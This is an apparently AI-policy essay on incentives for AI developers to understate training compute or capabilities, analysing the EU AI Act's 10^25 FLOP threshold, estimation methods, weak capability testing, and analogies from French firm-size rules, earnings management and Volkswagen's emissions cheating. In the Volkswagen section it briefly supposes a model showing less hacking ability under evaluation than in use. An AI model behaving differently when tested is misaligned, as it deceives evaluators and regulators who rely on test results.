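# Incentives for AI developers to understate capabilities or compute

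## What counts as understating capabilities or compute?

Outsiders have trouble checking what AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say about what their models can do and how much computation went into training them. People who distrust these claims usually suspect exaggeration, since a company that is raising money or selling a product has obvious reasons to look impressive. But some laws, contracts and company policies place burdens on developers that report high capabilities or compute, which gives the developers they apply to a reason to understate them.

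A hypothetical firm wants to offer a language model in Europe. Its main training run took 9.6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and it used another 6 × 10^23 to generate private training data and do a last round of training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The firm's total is 1.02 × 10^25, which is 2% over the threshold. If it reports only the 9.6 × 10^24 from the main run, the presumption doesn't apply, though the Commission can still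 single out a model below the threshold on other grounds. Real firms may well face this situation. In April, Bertuzzi wrote of an expectation that tens of models would pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

An understatement is any statement, omission, definition or choice of test that leaves an audience with too low an estimate of a developer's capabilities or compute. An overclaim is a statement that leaves an audience with too high an estimate of either. Neither definition depends on intent. An engineer who undercounts and reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP has understated the firm's compute just as much as an executive who picks that number to avoid the law. A true statement can also be an understatement if it predictably leads readers to an estimate that is too low.

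To show that a developer understated its capabilities or compute, you have to establish the true value and what the audience came away believing. To show that the understatement was deliberate, you also have to establish that the developer knew, and evidence of a motive doesn't establish any of these facts.

### Training compute and the two ways to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a count, easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training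 the imaginary firm's model would require about 54,000 such chips running for a week.

Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. One way to estimate them starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed actually achieved

*Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as a worked example. Its developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their peak and calculated 2,500 × 86,400 (seconds per day) × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

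The last factor is the least certain. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the usual share for language models between 20% and 60%. Someone who knows the chips and the running time exactly but has to guess the share within that range can be wrong by a factor of three.

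The other estimate starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of one, on which it trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers apply the formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The imaginary firm's main run would fit a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula then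 counts only those active parameters.

The short formula works well when its inputs are known. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare its result, 3.8 × 10^25, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They also report earlier work in which the hardware and model estimates stayed within a factor of two of each other even when researchers had to guess some inputs. That is accurate enough for studying trends over years in which compute grew fourfold annually, but not for determining whether a model estimated at 1.02 × 10^25 is above or below 10^25. The uncertainty is much larger when a developer discloses almost nothing. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction for its most speculative entries, which include GPT-4.

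A compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, is an amount of training compute above which a law applies, or applies more strictly. Heim and Koessler support such thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it tends to rise and fall with a model's capabilities. But they call compute an imperfect proxy, and want regulators to use it as a first filter and decide on safeguards only after studying the model more closely.

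### Capability evaluations and elicitation

That closer study is done through capability evaluations, in which testers give a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. To evaluate hacking ability, for example, testers might give the model fifty programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. They can write better prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, allow more time, or let the model try again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a given program on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over ten attempts, it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer could honestly report either figure, but 65% is a much better guide to the danger, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked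 and keep trying.

Improvements that a developer adds after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler. Testers who examine a model without these improvements may be seeing a considerably weaker version than its users will eventually have.

Completing a task in an evaluation therefore shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model failed under those conditions. How strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks the ability depends on how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

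Several developers have tied their own conduct to such results through safety frameworks, which are published policies that link safeguards to the capability levels their models may reach. A capability trigger is the level at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. It plays roughly the same role as a compute threshold but is far less mechanical to apply. Two teams testing the same model can get results as far apart as 10% and 65%, while two people counting FLOP from the same logs, under the same definition, will get nearly the same number.

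### Five forms

The crudest way for the imaginary firm to get under the threshold is to report a false figure, telling the Commission that its total was 9.6 × 10^24 when its logs add up to 1.02 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both the hardware-based and the model-based estimates, because a large gap between them may be a sign of misreporting. This would catch a developer that cut its figure to a tenth and neglected to adjust the other estimate. It would probably not catch a 6% understatement, which is smaller than the usual difference between honest estimates. The Commission also accepts figures that are accurate to within 30%.

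Silence is harder to classify because its effect depends on what the audience infers from it. Few developers report their training compute, according to Erben and colleagues. A researcher who finds no figure in a press release can assume a wide range and, if the range is sensible, be uncertain without being misled. But where the law requires every developer above a threshold to notify a regulator such as the Commission, a developer that stays silent is in effect claiming to be below the threshold, which is an understatement if it is above it.

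Suppose instead that the firm reports 9.6 × 10^24 as "pre-training compute", the usual name for compute used in the main run. The number is correct, but readers who take it for the total will underestimate the firm's compute, so it is an understatement by favourable definition. (The Commission counts privately generated training data, so the firm remains above its threshold.) Accounting conventions leave plenty of room for such definitions. A common one, given in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts the operations required to train the final version of a system, which excludes failed runs and abandoned variants. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that narrow accounting lets developers report misleadingly low costs. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost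 of under $6 million excluded the stronger model that had served as its teacher. Where the rules are loose, they expect "creative compliance", meaning that developers will shift work into whatever activities the rules exempt.

A narrow definition is not suspicious in itself, though, because researchers with no model to sell also disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because research on how performance grows with compute is based on pre-training figures, and because later training usually added around 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. A year later, Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the finished model.

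A firm can also understate its model's capabilities without a false statement by testing the model weakly. Suppose it gives the model one attempt at each hacking task, with a plain prompt and no tools, and publishes a success rate of 10%. The rate is accurate for that test, but a reader who takes it as the limit of the model's ability will underestimate it, perhaps by a wide margin. The firm's motive is hard to infer from a weak test. Good elicitation takes skilled staff, time and computing budget, so a poor effort can come from a rushed launch as easily as from a wish not to find out what the model can do.

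The firm's remaining option is to train its model less. If it cuts the training text from 16 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, the main run falls to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the total, with the extra 6 × 10^23, to 9.6 × 10^24, which it reports accurately. The firm has the same motive as one that lies and reports the same number, but the number is now true and misleads nobody. As Heim and Koessler point out, a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable, so long as the design and the training method stay the same. Lawmakers may welcome this reduction or regard it as a waste, but it is not a misstatement. Many models reported just under a legal threshold would therefore be good evidence that the threshold affects what developers do, but rather poor evidence that any of them lied.

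It is less clear whether a firm is understating when it cuts the compute that counts under the law and makes up the lost capability by other means. Erben and colleagues warn that each legal definition creates an incentive to design models that comply on paper but defeat the purpose of counting compute. A developer might keep reusing an old base model and improve it with later training that needs little compute. Its compute figure would be accurate, but a regulator who judged capability by compute would get too low an estimate, and in that sense the developer would have understated the model's capability.

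### The audiences

Developers speak to regulators, investors, customers, business partners, rivals and the public, and may have reason to understate a fact to one of them and overstate it to another. A training run of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP brings legal duties if a regulator learns of it. An investor may see the same figure as a sign that the firm can afford to compete, and a larger one would be better still. Customers pay for capability, so developers mostly lean towards overstating it to them. A contract with a business partner may have terms that change once a model reaches some stated level, and the developer's incentive then depends on who gains from the change. Rivals might learn from any detail, which is a reason to say nothing. The public may be impressed or alarmed by a powerful model, and a developer can't always tell in advance which.

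A developer may want to report a low compute figure even without a regulatory motive, because it makes the developer look efficient. A firm that claims to have matched its rivals with a tenth of their compute is advertising the skill of its engineers. If the figure leaves out some of the compute used, the firm understates its compute and overstates its efficiency. The dispute over DeepSeek-V3's reported cost is about a figure of this kind.

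A public statement reaches all of these audiences at once, which limits how far a developer can tailor it to any one of them. This limit is weaker for regulatory filings, because investors may not see the figures that a regulator receives. The European Commission, for example, commits to protecting the confidential business information it obtains while supervising developers.

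## When does understating pay, and what happened in other regulated industries?

A developer that understates its compute to a regulator may save money on compliance and lose some from investors who would have liked the higher figure. In purely financial terms, understating pays when

cost avoided > (chance of detection × penalty) + value lost with other audiences

The cost avoided is what the developer would have spent or given up by reporting the true figure, such as the price of extra safety testing or the sales lost while a launch waits. The chance of detection is the probability that someone with the power to punish the developer learns the true figure. The penalty can include fines, a ban from the market and a damaged reputation, and the developer usually still has to meet its original duties. The value lost with other audiences is how much more investors, customers and recruits would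 have offered if the developer had reported the higher figure.

Suppose the hypothetical firm that is 2% over the EU's threshold would have to spend €10 million to comply. Reporting a lower figure would avoid that expense but cost it €2 million in lost investment, for a net saving of €8 million. If the penalty were €15 million, the firm would gain from understating as long as the chance of detection was below 8/15, or about 53%. If it had a turnover of €10 billion and expected a fine of 3% of that, or €300 million, it would gain only if the chance was below 2.7%. The same law can therefore strongly deter a large developer but barely deter a small one.

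Outsiders can't observe most of these terms. They can read the maximum fine in the law, but if the law is new, they can only guess what fine a regulator would impose. Developers know roughly what compliance costs them, but they have a reason to exaggerate it when they lobby. Nobody can observe how much investment a developer loses by reporting a lower figure, though the loss is probably close to zero if the figure goes only to a regulator that keeps it confidential.

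The chance of detection is the hardest to estimate, even for the developer. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from a newsletter on AI policy, argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to a government when it has a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for false figures and secret training runs, which leave logs and involve many employees. It is less persuasive for a favourable definition, which a firm can defend as an honest reading of the rules, or a weak test, which may leave no evidence of intent. The chance of getting caught also may not be good yet. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, lists better tracking and detection of compute use among its urgent recommendations.

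A firm that gets under the threshold honestly, by training a smaller model, risks no penalty but gives up whatever the extra capability would have earned. Firms that had planned to go only slightly over the threshold give up the least this way, but they would also have to understate the least to appear under it.

### French firms with 49 employees

A legal threshold often creates a notch, a point at which a small rise in a reported quantity brings a sudden jump in cost. A flat charge of €1,000 on everyone who earns more than €50,000 creates a notch. A higher tax rate on income above €50,000 does not, because someone who earns €50,001 pays the higher rate on only one euro. Under the flat charge, someone who earns €50,500 would keep more by earning €50,000. People who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the limit therefore gather at it and leave a gap above it, a pattern economists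 call bunching.

French labour law created a notch of this kind at 50 employees. For many years, a firm that reached that size had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with a budget from the employer), form a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these duties from tax returns filed between 1995 and 2007. Far more manufacturing firms reported 49 employees than 50. Firms at 49 were also more likely to stay at that size, with 12% of firms reporting exactly 49 employees two years running, against 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

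The number of firms normally falls with size along a curve called a power law, with each doubling of size cutting the number by the same proportion. Garicano and his co-authors worked out what extra cost would lead profit-seeking firms to depart from this curve as French firms did. A one-off cost at 50 employees would produce a spike at 49 and a gap just above the threshold. A cost for every worker would also shrink all the larger firms, lowering the whole curve beyond the gap. The tax data showed that drop too, and the best fit was a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In this model, the burden jumps from nothing to about a fifth of one worker's annual pay when a firm hires its 50th employee, then rises with each further hire. A firm gains from crossing the threshold only if it can grow to about 59 employees. The researchers estimated the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or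 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

The 3.4% figure depends on whether firms that reported 49 employees actually had 49. Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. Employers risked heavy fines and prison, France had about one inspector for every hundred firms with ten or more employees, and workers are harder to hide than revenue. Investment per worker and hours per worker also rose just below the threshold, which suggests that firms were getting more out of their existing staff instead of hiring.

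Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the declared numbers against social-security records. Employers file these for each worker, mostly through certified payroll software, so they are hard to manipulate. When the researchers used these records to recalculate each firm's size under the tax return's definition (the average headcount at the end of the four quarters), the spike at 49 disappeared. About 50% of firms well below the threshold declared fewer workers than they had, compared with about 70% of firms with a true size of 50.

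The share of firms declaring exactly one worker too few jumped among firms that truly had 50 workers, the share declaring two too few jumped among those with 51, and so on, with traces of the pattern in firms more than 20 workers over the threshold. Each of these understatements brings the declared number to 49. Overstatements showed no such jumps, so the pattern is hard to attribute to random error.

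Firms could do this because almost nobody checked the number. The headcount on a tax return generally had no effect on the tax due, so tax inspectors ignored it. The labour code used a different measure, based on full-time equivalents, which staff and outside unions lacked the information to calculate. They could see only the declared size, which was public, so firms escaped the law by misreporting it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reached 50, but barely moved when the true size reached 50.

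The legal measure was also open to dispute. One employer refused to share profits for 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. Its auditor calculated 49.98 for November 2004, and an auditor working for the staff calculated 50.31. Some of the workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court ruled in their favour in 2017. An AI developer and a regulator who disagree about which training runs to count could have a similar dispute over a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

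Taken at face value, the payroll records imply that the whole spike came from misreporting rather than real restraint. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms declaring just under 50 employees grew about as much, on average, as those declaring just over. But true headcounts changed slightly less from year to year in firms just below the threshold, which hints at a real effect. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found fewer innovating firms just below 50 employees, and a weaker response to new demand among firms of that size. This suggests that some firms did hold back, although an earlier version of the study relied on declared sizes. The rise in investment and hours per worker is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving workers out of a headcount raises any figure calculated per declared worker.

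The estimate of a 2.3% labour tax comes mainly from the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50, not from the spike, which is why Garicano and his co-authors got similar results from social-security data. But they infer the cost of the duties from firms' sizes by assuming that firms above the threshold carry out those duties, and many didn't. Misreporting therefore probably explains most of the spike, and restraint some smaller part of the shortage of larger firms.

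Only 10% to 20% of firms declared the size shown in their payroll records, and about half declared too few workers even when they had nothing to gain. A developer's compute figure turning out to be too low is therefore weak evidence of a motive on its own. The evidence in France was the sudden change at 50 employees, which researchers could see only because they had two sources for each of thousands of firms. With a few dozen AI models near a threshold, a spike could easily be due to chance, so a regulator would have to examine individual models, preferably with records that the developer didn't write for the purpose. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a brief on the same research, makes a similar proposal for France, where the government already holds the payroll data.

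The French work also shows the limits of the pay-off condition, which assumes that a firm acts as a single decision-maker carefully weighing gains and losses. Askenazy and his co-authors point out that some managers avoid a works council because they dislike sharing authority, regardless of the effect on profits. Others obey the law on principle, or don't know that they could get away with breaking it.

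### Political scrutiny and reported profits

A firm may have reason to look smaller or weaker even where no law sets a threshold. Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, argued that high reported profits attract the attention of politicians, who may respond with taxes, price controls or antitrust cases. Under their political cost hypothesis, firms facing this scrutiny should prefer accounting methods that lower their reported profits. They tested this by studying how companies lobbied over a proposal to adjust American accounts for inflation. Among firms whose reported profits would have fallen, the larger ones were more likely to support the change. But size is a rough measure of political exposure, and large firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

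*Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) provides a more direct test. American manufacturers can ask the government for protection from foreign competitors, and the US International Trade Commission then investigates whether imports have seriously injured the industry. Profits are part of the evidence, so a firm that wants tariffs or quotas benefits from reporting low profits. Shareholders and lenders would also gain from protection, so they have little reason to punish the firm for a bad report. In terms of the pay-off condition, understating profits helps the firm avoid losing protection and sacrifices unusually little value with other audiences.

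Jones studied 23 firms in five industries, including cars, steel and footwear, that were the subject of investigations in the first half of the 1980s. She looked at accruals, which are accounting entries that change profit without any cash changing hands. A firm that decides that more of its customers will fail to pay their bills, for example, lowers this year's profit through an accrual. Some accruals are a normal result of doing business, and Jones used each firm's earlier years to predict them:

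normal accruals = a + b × change in revenue + c × property, plant and equipment

She divided the terms by the firm's total assets in the previous year so that the firm's growth wouldn't distort the comparison. She treated accruals that the formula didn't predict as discretionary, meaning that managers had probably chosen them. In the year of the Commission's investigation, discretionary accruals were significantly negative, so managers appeared to be lowering their reported profits.

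A steel company in real trouble may write down its stock and close plants for honest reasons, but the formula can label these entries "discretionary" and so mistake them for manipulation. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, found that models of this type wrongly flag too many firms with extreme financial results, and firms seeking import relief are often in that position. Jones's result is still decent evidence that firms understate when officials reward it, but a sample of 23 firms can't show how common this is.

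Accruals resemble a developer's choices about testing. An accountant who sets aside more for bad debts and an engineer who gives a model one attempt instead of ten are both making a defensible judgement that lowers a number outsiders will read. However, an accrual that lowers profit this year generally raises it in a later year, while a weak capability score can stand until somebody runs a better test.

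### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The official results were accurate for the test conditions but greatly understated emissions in ordinary driving. An AI model would do the equivalent if it showed less hacking ability under evaluation than in use.

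Regulators missed the problem in their own laboratories. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. After the results came out in 2014, the company blamed technical faults and offered a recall, which failed to fix the cars. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when American regulators were threatening to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the tests. Fines, settlements and repairs have cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

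Volkswagen's penalty far exceeded what it had saved, but its managers may have judged the chance of detection to be low, and for about six years it was. The cheating also didn't hurt sales, since customers were pleased to buy a car that seemed both clean and powerful. Detection became likely once outsiders measured the cars in normal use. Outsiders can do the same with a released AI model, but not with one that a developer keeps for its own staff. Intent would also be harder to prove with AI, because a developer can get a low score simply by not trying very hard, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that recognised the test.

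### When silence gives a firm away

Economic theory also gives a reason to expect firms to reveal good figures even when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that an audience may treat silence as bad news and so push firms to disclose.

Suppose ten firms sell products with quality scores from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5. The firm with a 10 then gains by publishing its score. That lowers the average among the silent firms to 5, so the firm with a 9 publishes too. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and by then everyone knows its score. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if buyers know that a silent firm has the information, outsiders can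 verify the figure, and the audience always prefers a higher one. The first condition is doubtful for a developer that never tested its model properly.

Unravelling can fail when a second audience prefers a lower figure. Imagine four developers whose models took 6, 8, 12 and 14 × 10^24 FLOP. Investors add €1 million to a firm's value for every 10^24 FLOP they believe it used. A regulator imposes duties costing €9 million on any firm that discloses more than 10 × 10^24 FLOP, but can't act against a silent one. If the largest developer discloses, it is worth €5 million (14 − 9). If it stays silent, it is worth at least €6 million, even if investors assume it is the smallest of the four. The developer at 12 would be worth only €3 million if it disclosed, so it stays silent too. Investors therefore know that the silent group includes both large developers, which makes silence attractive to the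 small ones as well. All four stay silent, and investors value each at the average of €10 million.

The outcome changes if the regulator may presume that a silent developer is over the threshold and impose the duties on it. The two small developers then disclose to escape the duties. Investors learn that the remaining two are large, and the developer at 14 discloses to distinguish itself from the one at 12. Whether outsiders can learn anything from silence therefore depends on what the regulator may do about it. Without the presumption, a silent developer could have a small model or could be hiding a large one to avoid the duties.

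### Is compute like headcount?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, questions the comparison between compute thresholds and laws based on a firm's size. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), he argues that size-based rules, such as American banking law, at least work against firms' general desire to grow. Compute is a cost, so developers would like to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example is a Cohere model that he says outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of its parameters. If trained on the same amount of text, such a model would also use about an eighteenth of the training compute.

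If Ball is right, a low compute figure is less suspicious than a declared headcount of 49, because the developer may have found a way to train with less compute and reported the figure accurately. But if investors admire the efficiency, the last term of the pay-off condition disappears or even becomes a gain, and only the chance of detection and the penalty deter a false figure.

But the contrast with French firms is weaker than the one with banks. Workers are a cost too, and an employer that could produce the same goods with 49 people instead of 55 would want to do so under any law. Firms want to grow sales and profit, and they hire because they have to. Developers treat compute much the same way. They want to use less of it to reach a given level of capability, but those at the frontier have mostly used their efficiency gains to train more capable models, and their total compute has kept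 rising. Ball grants that they aim for massive scale. His argument best fits a smaller developer with a fixed goal, such as a model good enough for office work. Such a developer may drop below a threshold without thinking about the law.

His objection doesn't apply to rules based on capability. A developer might try to cut compute to save money, but no developer is trying to make its models less capable for that reason. A safety framework that requires costly safeguards for highly capable models therefore burdens the capability that developers are working to increase, and a developer can escape that burden only by holding the model back or understating what it can do.

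## Does the EU's compute threshold reward a lower figure?

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models in its systemic-risk class. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, though the developer can dispute this. A developer that wants to stay out of the class therefore has a reason to report low compute or, if its compute is plainly above the threshold, to argue that its model is weak.

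The threshold creates a notch, like the French one at 50 employees. The duties don't grow with compute above it, so a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would save nothing by reporting 3 × 10^25. It would have to hide 80% of its compute to get under the threshold. A developer that used 1.01 × 10^25 would have to hide only about 1%, so the incentive to report a false figure is strongest for developers whose models are just over the threshold.

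### From the threshold to the duties

Article 52 gives a provider (a developer that puts a model on the EU market) two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the threshold, or once it learns that the model will. The two weeks can begin before training does. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers allocate computing power well in advance, so they should estimate the total before the main run. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because its later training counts towards the same model. A provider that released a model at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and then used 3 × 10^23 more to improve it would then have to notify the Commission.

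Article 55 then imposes duties such as evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that these risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

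Developers of open-source models have more to lose by crossing the threshold. Below it, they are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, if they meet licensing conditions and don't charge for the model. They lose these exemptions once the model is in the systemic-risk class.

The release date also matters, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one main training run as the same model, so a developer gets the extra time if it keeps improving an old base model, but not if it trains a new one from scratch. This gives developers a reason to call a new product an update. That description is true if the base is the same, but the Commission would need training records to check.

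The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. If it designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, the duties begin when it informs the provider. If it discovers that a provider failed to report a model above the threshold, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, and the provider can face a fine. A developer that hides such a model therefore breaches the Article 55 duties for as long as it doesn't carry them out.

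Outsiders may eventually be able to see which models are in the class. *Article 52* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of them, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains how to file a notification but doesn't name any notified models. With a complete list, a rival or customer who suspected that a model was over the threshold could check whether the Commission had classified it.

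### What counts towards the total

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, later training and the generation of private training data, including data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If it starts from an existing model or merges several, it must also count the compute that went into those.

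Providers can leave out the compute used for tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. They can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count either.

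Suppose a developer trains a model with 90 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 90 billion × 18 trillion, or 9.72 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 3% under the threshold. But 2 trillion of the tokens are private synthetic data that the model itself generated partway through training. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter instead of six, so the synthetic data adds 2 × 90 billion × 2 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, 0.8% over the threshold.

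If the developer left out the compute used to generate data, it would understate its total compute by less than 4% and appear to be outside the class. An engineer used to the standard formula could easily leave it out by accident.

The developer also has several honest ways to get under the threshold. It could generate the same amount of data with a 10-billion-parameter model, which would add only 4 × 10^22 FLOP and bring the total to 9.76 × 10^24. It could train on 150 billion fewer tokens, less than 1% of the total, and finish just under 10^25, though this would leave almost no room for later improvements. It could also publish the synthetic data, since the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. That would give its rivals 2 trillion tokens, and the Commission might object if the developer published them only to lower its compute total.

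A developer that plans ahead therefore has little reason to lie about a small overshoot. It has more reason to lie if it discovers the overshoot after training, or if it would have to cut so much compute that the model would perform worse. For example, if it had kept only one in ten of the synthetic tokens it generated, it would have to count 20 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Its total would then be about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and getting under the threshold would take a much larger change.

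Distillation allows a much larger gap between compute and capability. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model and 5 × 10^24 to train a student, then release only the student. It would have to count the compute used to generate any private data with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student could be far more capable than one would expect from its reported compute, even though the developer had followed the rules.

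The teacher might itself fall under the Act. Models used only for research and development before release are exempt, but the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product. It is unclear whether training a student is such a process.

A company that modifies someone else's model faces a different threshold. The Commission generally treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could use 9 × 10^24 to modify it without becoming its provider. That company has the usual incentive to understate its own compute, but it would gain from *overstating* the original's, because that raises the amount it can add.

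#### The 30% margin

A provider may use any estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If it reports 1.0 × 10^25, a true total of 1.3 × 10^25 is still within the margin. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is finished.

A developer with exact logs probably couldn't justify reporting a lower number, although the rule, read literally, might allow it. For example, a developer whose logs add up to 1.008 × 10^25 might report 7.8 × 10^24 and say that the truth was within 30% of its estimate. But the Act's threshold applies to the compute actually used, and the guidelines can't change the Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Providers must also document how they made their estimate, so a developer that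 ignored its own logs would either leave evidence of this or have to falsify the documentation.

Developers round the compute figure to two significant digits in a notification, but not when determining whether they have to send one. A figure of 1.008 × 10^25 is therefore over the threshold, even though the notification gives it as 1.0 × 10^25, which looks exactly at the threshold.

### Arguing that a model is weak

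When a provider over the threshold notifies the Commission, it can try to show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. This usually means arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider therefore gains from low benchmark scores, just as it gained from a low compute figure before it crossed the threshold. Compute still matters because the Commission considers how far the model is over the threshold.

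The argument may well be true. The Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as models improve. Bertuzzi noted in April 2026 that the compute threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. A model trained with 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP could now be well behind the most advanced models.

But the same procedure rewards weak testing, because the European Commission asks for benchmark results. If the notification is due before training ends, the developer may have to use smaller models to forecast those results. Honest forecasts can differ considerably, so a developer could pick a pessimistic one without saying anything it knows to be false.

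The Commission won't accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for leaving the class, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. This makes sense as a safety rule, but it means that a company with a powerful, well-protected model can gain in this procedure only from evidence that the model is less powerful.

Several rules limit how much a provider can gain from a misleading argument. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse the decision. It can also later designate the model on other grounds.

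A developer's own marketing may also undermine its argument. The developer can describe a model as mediocre in a confidential filing that investors may never see, but the Commission can also read the launch announcement that compares the model with the best in the world. Either the filing or the announcement is likely to be misleading.

### Would a false figure pay?

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

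The AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, might have changed this for small firms. It added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of slightly larger "small mid-cap" enterprises, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an August summary by another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, still gives the maximum for general-purpose models as the higher of the two amounts and mentions no exception. The calculations below assume that small providers face the €15 million maximum.

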